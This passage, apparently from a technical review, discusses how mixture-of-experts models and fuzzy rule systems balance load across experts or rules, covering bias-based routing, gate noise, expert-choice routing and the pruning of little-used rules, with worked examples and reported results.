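Removing the first rule helps the gate less than it helps the consequents. While that rule is absent, the gate's gradient adjusts the weak rules' scores only relative to one another. If just one rule remains, its activation is 1 whatever its score, so the score gets no gradient. The weak rules learn better consequents, but nothing directly raises their activation once the first rule returns.

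Rules that rank low on every input also gain little. If the gate is saturated, the highest-ranked remaining rule takes almost all the weight, so with $P=0.5$ the rule ranked $m$th on an input has an average activation of about $2^{-m}$. This is 3% for the fifth-ranked rule and 0.1% for the tenth.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues tested DropRule on ten regression data sets with 500 to 45,730 examples. They reduced the inputs to at most five features with two membership functions each, which gave 32 rules on nine data sets and 16 on the tenth. With ordinary mini-batch gradient descent, test error hardly changed when they added DropRule, penalized large consequent parameters, or did both. All these versions did worse than ridge regression, a simple linear method, on seven of the ten data sets.

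AdaBound, an optimiser that adapts each parameter's learning rate within limits, helped far more. Adding both DropRule and the parameter penalty to AdaBound lowered the error further on three of the ten data sets and made little difference on many others. The ablation does not include AdaBound with only DropRule added, so it does not show how much each addition contributed.

The experiments also measured prediction error, not average activation, so they are weak evidence about collapse. The design limited starvation because each membership function belonged to half the rules. A rule that rarely fired therefore shared its antecedent parameters with rules that fired often, and only its consequent could starve.

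### A bias that changes only the selection

Wang, Gao and colleagues act on the first step, in which a higher score brings an expert more inputs. Their 2024 method gives each expert a bias $b_r$, which starts at zero, and works as follows:

1. For each token, the gate selects the $k$ experts with the highest values of $s_r+b_r$.
2. After each batch, the method counts the tokens each expert received.
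3. It lowers the bias of every expert with more than the mean count by a fixed step $u$, and raises the bias of every expert with less by the same step.

The usual step is 0.001, but 0.01 makes a shorter example. Suppose every batch contains three tokens, the gate selects one of three experts for each, and the scores stay fixed. Token 1's scores for the three experts are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30, token 2's are 0.60, 0.57 and 0.40, and token 3's are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55.

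| Batch | Biases | Experts for tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 3 | −0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | −0.03, 0.02, 0.03 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the fourth batch, token 3 goes to expert 3, whose biased score of 0.58 just exceeds expert 1's 0.57. But the layer multiplies expert 3's output by its original score of 0.55. The bias reflects how busy an expert has been, not how well it suits the token. If the bias also entered the mixing weight, an expert's output would grow merely because the expert had been idle, and every adjustment to the bias would change the model's output even when the selection stayed the same.

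The bias gets no gradient and adds none to the gate's, so it does not compete with the task loss as a penalty does. But an expert selected through the bias despite a low score has a small weight, so it learns little from that token. A TSK system has no selection step for the bias to act on, so adding a bias to a rule's score would change the rule's activation and therefore the prediction.

*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* interprets the update as a step towards solving an assignment problem, in which the goal is to maximize the total score while giving the experts equal loads. The biases make busy experts less likely to be selected. In the example, the final assignment has a total score of 1.72, the highest possible with one token per expert. In a real model, the scores also change as the gate learns.

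Comparisons with penalties give mixed results. In models with 1 billion parameters, Wang, Gao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 9.50 with biases and 9.56 with a balancing penalty. With 3 billion parameters, the figures were 7.92 and 7.97. MaxVio was 0.04 in both models with biases, compared with 0.72 and 0.52 with the penalty. When they used a softmax gate instead of a sigmoid, the two methods had almost identical perplexities.

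Teng and colleagues found the opposite in a model with 10.3 billion parameters, which averaged 64.3% on seven benchmarks with biases and 66.3% with a penalty. They used a step of 0.01, which had made the biases fluctuate late in training in the earlier study. But biases also did worse than a penalty in a smaller model with a step of 0.001, scoring 50.8% against 54.0%. Li, Rothermel and colleagues also used biases with a step of 0.001, and found that loads became much more uneven as the number of experts grew.

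### When the biases lag behind

A fixed step limits how fast the biases can respond. In *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, Hernanz (2026) studied this in small language models with 32 experts per layer, 4 of them active per token. The experiments compared AdamW with Muon, an optimiser that gives an expert's weight matrices an update of about the same size however many tokens the expert receives.

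Muon therefore largely removes the second step of the loop, in which experts that receive more inputs learn faster. The correlation between an expert's load and the size of its update fell from 0.38 to 0.02. However, the average gap between the highest and lowest bias in the first mixture layer rose from 0.084 to 0.194, although Hernanz had expected the weaker correlation to make the loads easier to balance.

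The gate's inputs in that layer had come to share a direction, so the gate scored the same experts higher for every token. With a step of 0.001, the gap between two biases can grow by at most 0.002 per update, so a gap of 0.8 takes at least 400 updates. Meanwhile, the busiest expert received on average four to seven times an equal share, where the maximum was eight. Letting the biases change four times faster removed most of this overload after the warm-up. Subtracting the average input before the gate also removed it, with almost no effect on the loss.

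Many current models use biases, but often together with a penalty. Hernanz lists DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 as combining the two, and *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports the same for GLM-4.5. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that adds a penalty on each sequence and gradually shrinks the bias steps after warm-up, when routing has largely settled. Kimi K3 replaces fixed steps with biases calculated from the distribution of the previous batch's scores.

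### How often the bias overrides the gate

In their August 2026 post, Jin and colleagues found that Kimi K3's bias overrode the gate's first choice for more than 70% of tokens in some layers. It occasionally promoted experts that the gate's scores ranked below 400th out of 896. Balanced loads in these layers therefore give little information about which experts the gate scores highest.

An expert can rank low and still be a good match. If hundreds of experts have nearly equal scores, a small bias can lift one past all the others. How much this harms the model's output depends on how much worse the promoted experts' outputs are, and ranks don't measure that.

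*Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) set the trained bias to zero in Kimi-VL, a related model that processes images and text. The effective number of experts that image tokens used in each layer fell from 55 to 31, but the model's scores moved by at most 5 points on any test, which was within the noise for 120 questions. Much of the even use of experts was therefore unnecessary after training. The bias could still have mattered during training, when it influenced which experts learned from which tokens.

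### Noise in the gate's scores

Adding random noise to the scores also makes selection less dependent on them, because the gate occasionally sends a token to an expert just below the cut-off. Gumbel noise is a common choice, and Teng and colleagues include it in their general formula. If the gate adds Gumbel noise to the scores and selects the single expert with the highest total, it picks each expert with a probability equal to its softmax activation. An expert with an activation of 0.03 then processes 3% of such tokens instead of none, but an expert with an activation of 0.001 still processes only 0.1%.

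The effect of normally distributed noise shrinks even faster as a lead grows. If two experts' scores differ by 2 and each gets independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the lower-scoring expert wins about 8% of the time. If the gap is 6, it wins about once in 90,000 tokens. Noise can delay an early lead, as it did in Chen and colleagues' proof of specialisation, but it rarely reverses a large one unless the noise grows too.

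The drawback is that some tokens go to less suitable experts, and if the noise is switched off after training, the model routes tokens differently than it did during training. Noise is often combined with another method. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) combines it with a Switch-style penalty, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) with biases and a penalty on each sequence.

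### Fixing each expert's share

An assignment rule can make each expert's load independent of its scores. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains *expert choice* routing, in which each expert takes the $c$ tokens with the highest scores for it. For $N$ tokens and $R$ experts, setting $c=kN/R$ requires the same total computation as top-k routing. An expert with low scores for every token still receives $c$ tokens and can learn from them.

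However, the number of experts per token is no longer fixed. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) notes that some tokens are commonly selected by several experts and others by none. The larger problem for ordinary language models is that whether an expert selects a token depends on the other tokens, including later ones the model is supposed to predict.

Wang, Gao and colleagues calculate that a model with nine mixture layers, using an average of 2 of 16 experts per token, could leak more than 50 bits per token this way, which is enough to identify the next token. When they made experts choose from groups of 512 tokens instead of 8,192, the training loss fell abnormally, by about 10%. Shuffling the tokens between groups reduced the drop, which suggests that the model had been using the leaked information. During text generation, the later tokens do not exist yet, so experts cannot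 select tokens the same way. Diffusion language models avoid this problem because they process all positions together.

*Balanced assignment* instead gives every token an expert, keeps the loads equal, and chooses the arrangement with the highest total score. It also has to assign many tokens at once. On skewed data, both kinds of rule can force experts to handle unsuitable inputs. If 97 of 100 inputs are of one kind and each of four experts must take 25, at least 72 of the common inputs must go to experts other than their specialist.

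A looser rule selects a fixed number of experts from each of several groups, usually one group per device. This balances the load across devices, but an expert can still receive few or no tokens within its group. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* points out that the rule also limits which experts can work together. Choosing any 8 of 64 experts allows about 4.4 billion combinations, while choosing one from each of eight groups of eight allows about 16.8 million.

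### Deleting rules that hardly fire

The opposite response is to accept uneven use and remove the little-used components. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga did this in *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (2026), with a model that predicts how much water passes through a desalination membrane. They divided each of three features into low, medium and high, which gave 27 possible rules. They then added up each rule's firing levels over the training data and deleted every rule with less than 0.01 of the total, about a quarter of the equal share of 0.037. This left 15 rules.

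Khaled and colleagues used expert judgement to fix the membership functions in advance, and fitted the consequents only after pruning. The deletions were therefore not the result of competition between rules during training. A rule could fall below the threshold only because few examples came near the conditions it described, and its consequent would have been hard to estimate from so little data.

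Such a rule is unnecessary for that data set but may still be useful for the plant. None of the 15 remaining rules covers a high molecular weight combined with a high pressure difference. If the plant later operated under those conditions, the model would have to extrapolate from rules for other conditions.

In a system trained by gradient descent, a low average activation is harder to interpret. Wu's pruning method removes rules whose total activation is below half the median, merges rules that fire on similar inputs, and retrains the rest. On nine data sets, two rounds of pruning reduced 32 rules to between 8 and 24 on average. Test error usually changed by less than 1%.

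This shows that the removed rules contributed little, but any starved rule contributes little, and deleting it doesn't show what it would have learned with more training. The median is also a poor reference when the collapse is severe. If 2 of 32 rules hold 97% of the activation and the other 30 hold 0.1% each, the median is 0.1% and Wu's threshold removes none, while a fixed threshold of 0.01 removes all 30.

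*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) fitted 16 experts to artificial data from a mixture known to have fewer components, so the unused experts were clearly surplus. Without balancing, the effective number of experts settled at 6.09 when the components were equally common and 3.82 when they were not, almost exactly the true values. Keeping only about as many experts as there were true components preserved the accuracy. With strong balancing, the model needed nearly all 16, because the penalty had spread the same work over more experts.

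On Satellite, however, uniform regularisation made the classifier far more accurate by bringing neglected rules into use. Pruning the collapsed system's idle rules would have left it with a bad solution.

Training the idle rules before deciding whether to delete them is a practical way to tell the two cases apart. For a fuzzy system, this could mean widening their membership functions or leaving out the dominant rules on some examples. If error on held-out data then falls, the rules were untrained; otherwise, they are probably surplus. Wu's experiments offer some support for this order, since on most data sets, starting with many rules and pruning them gave test errors no higher than training the smaller number from the start.
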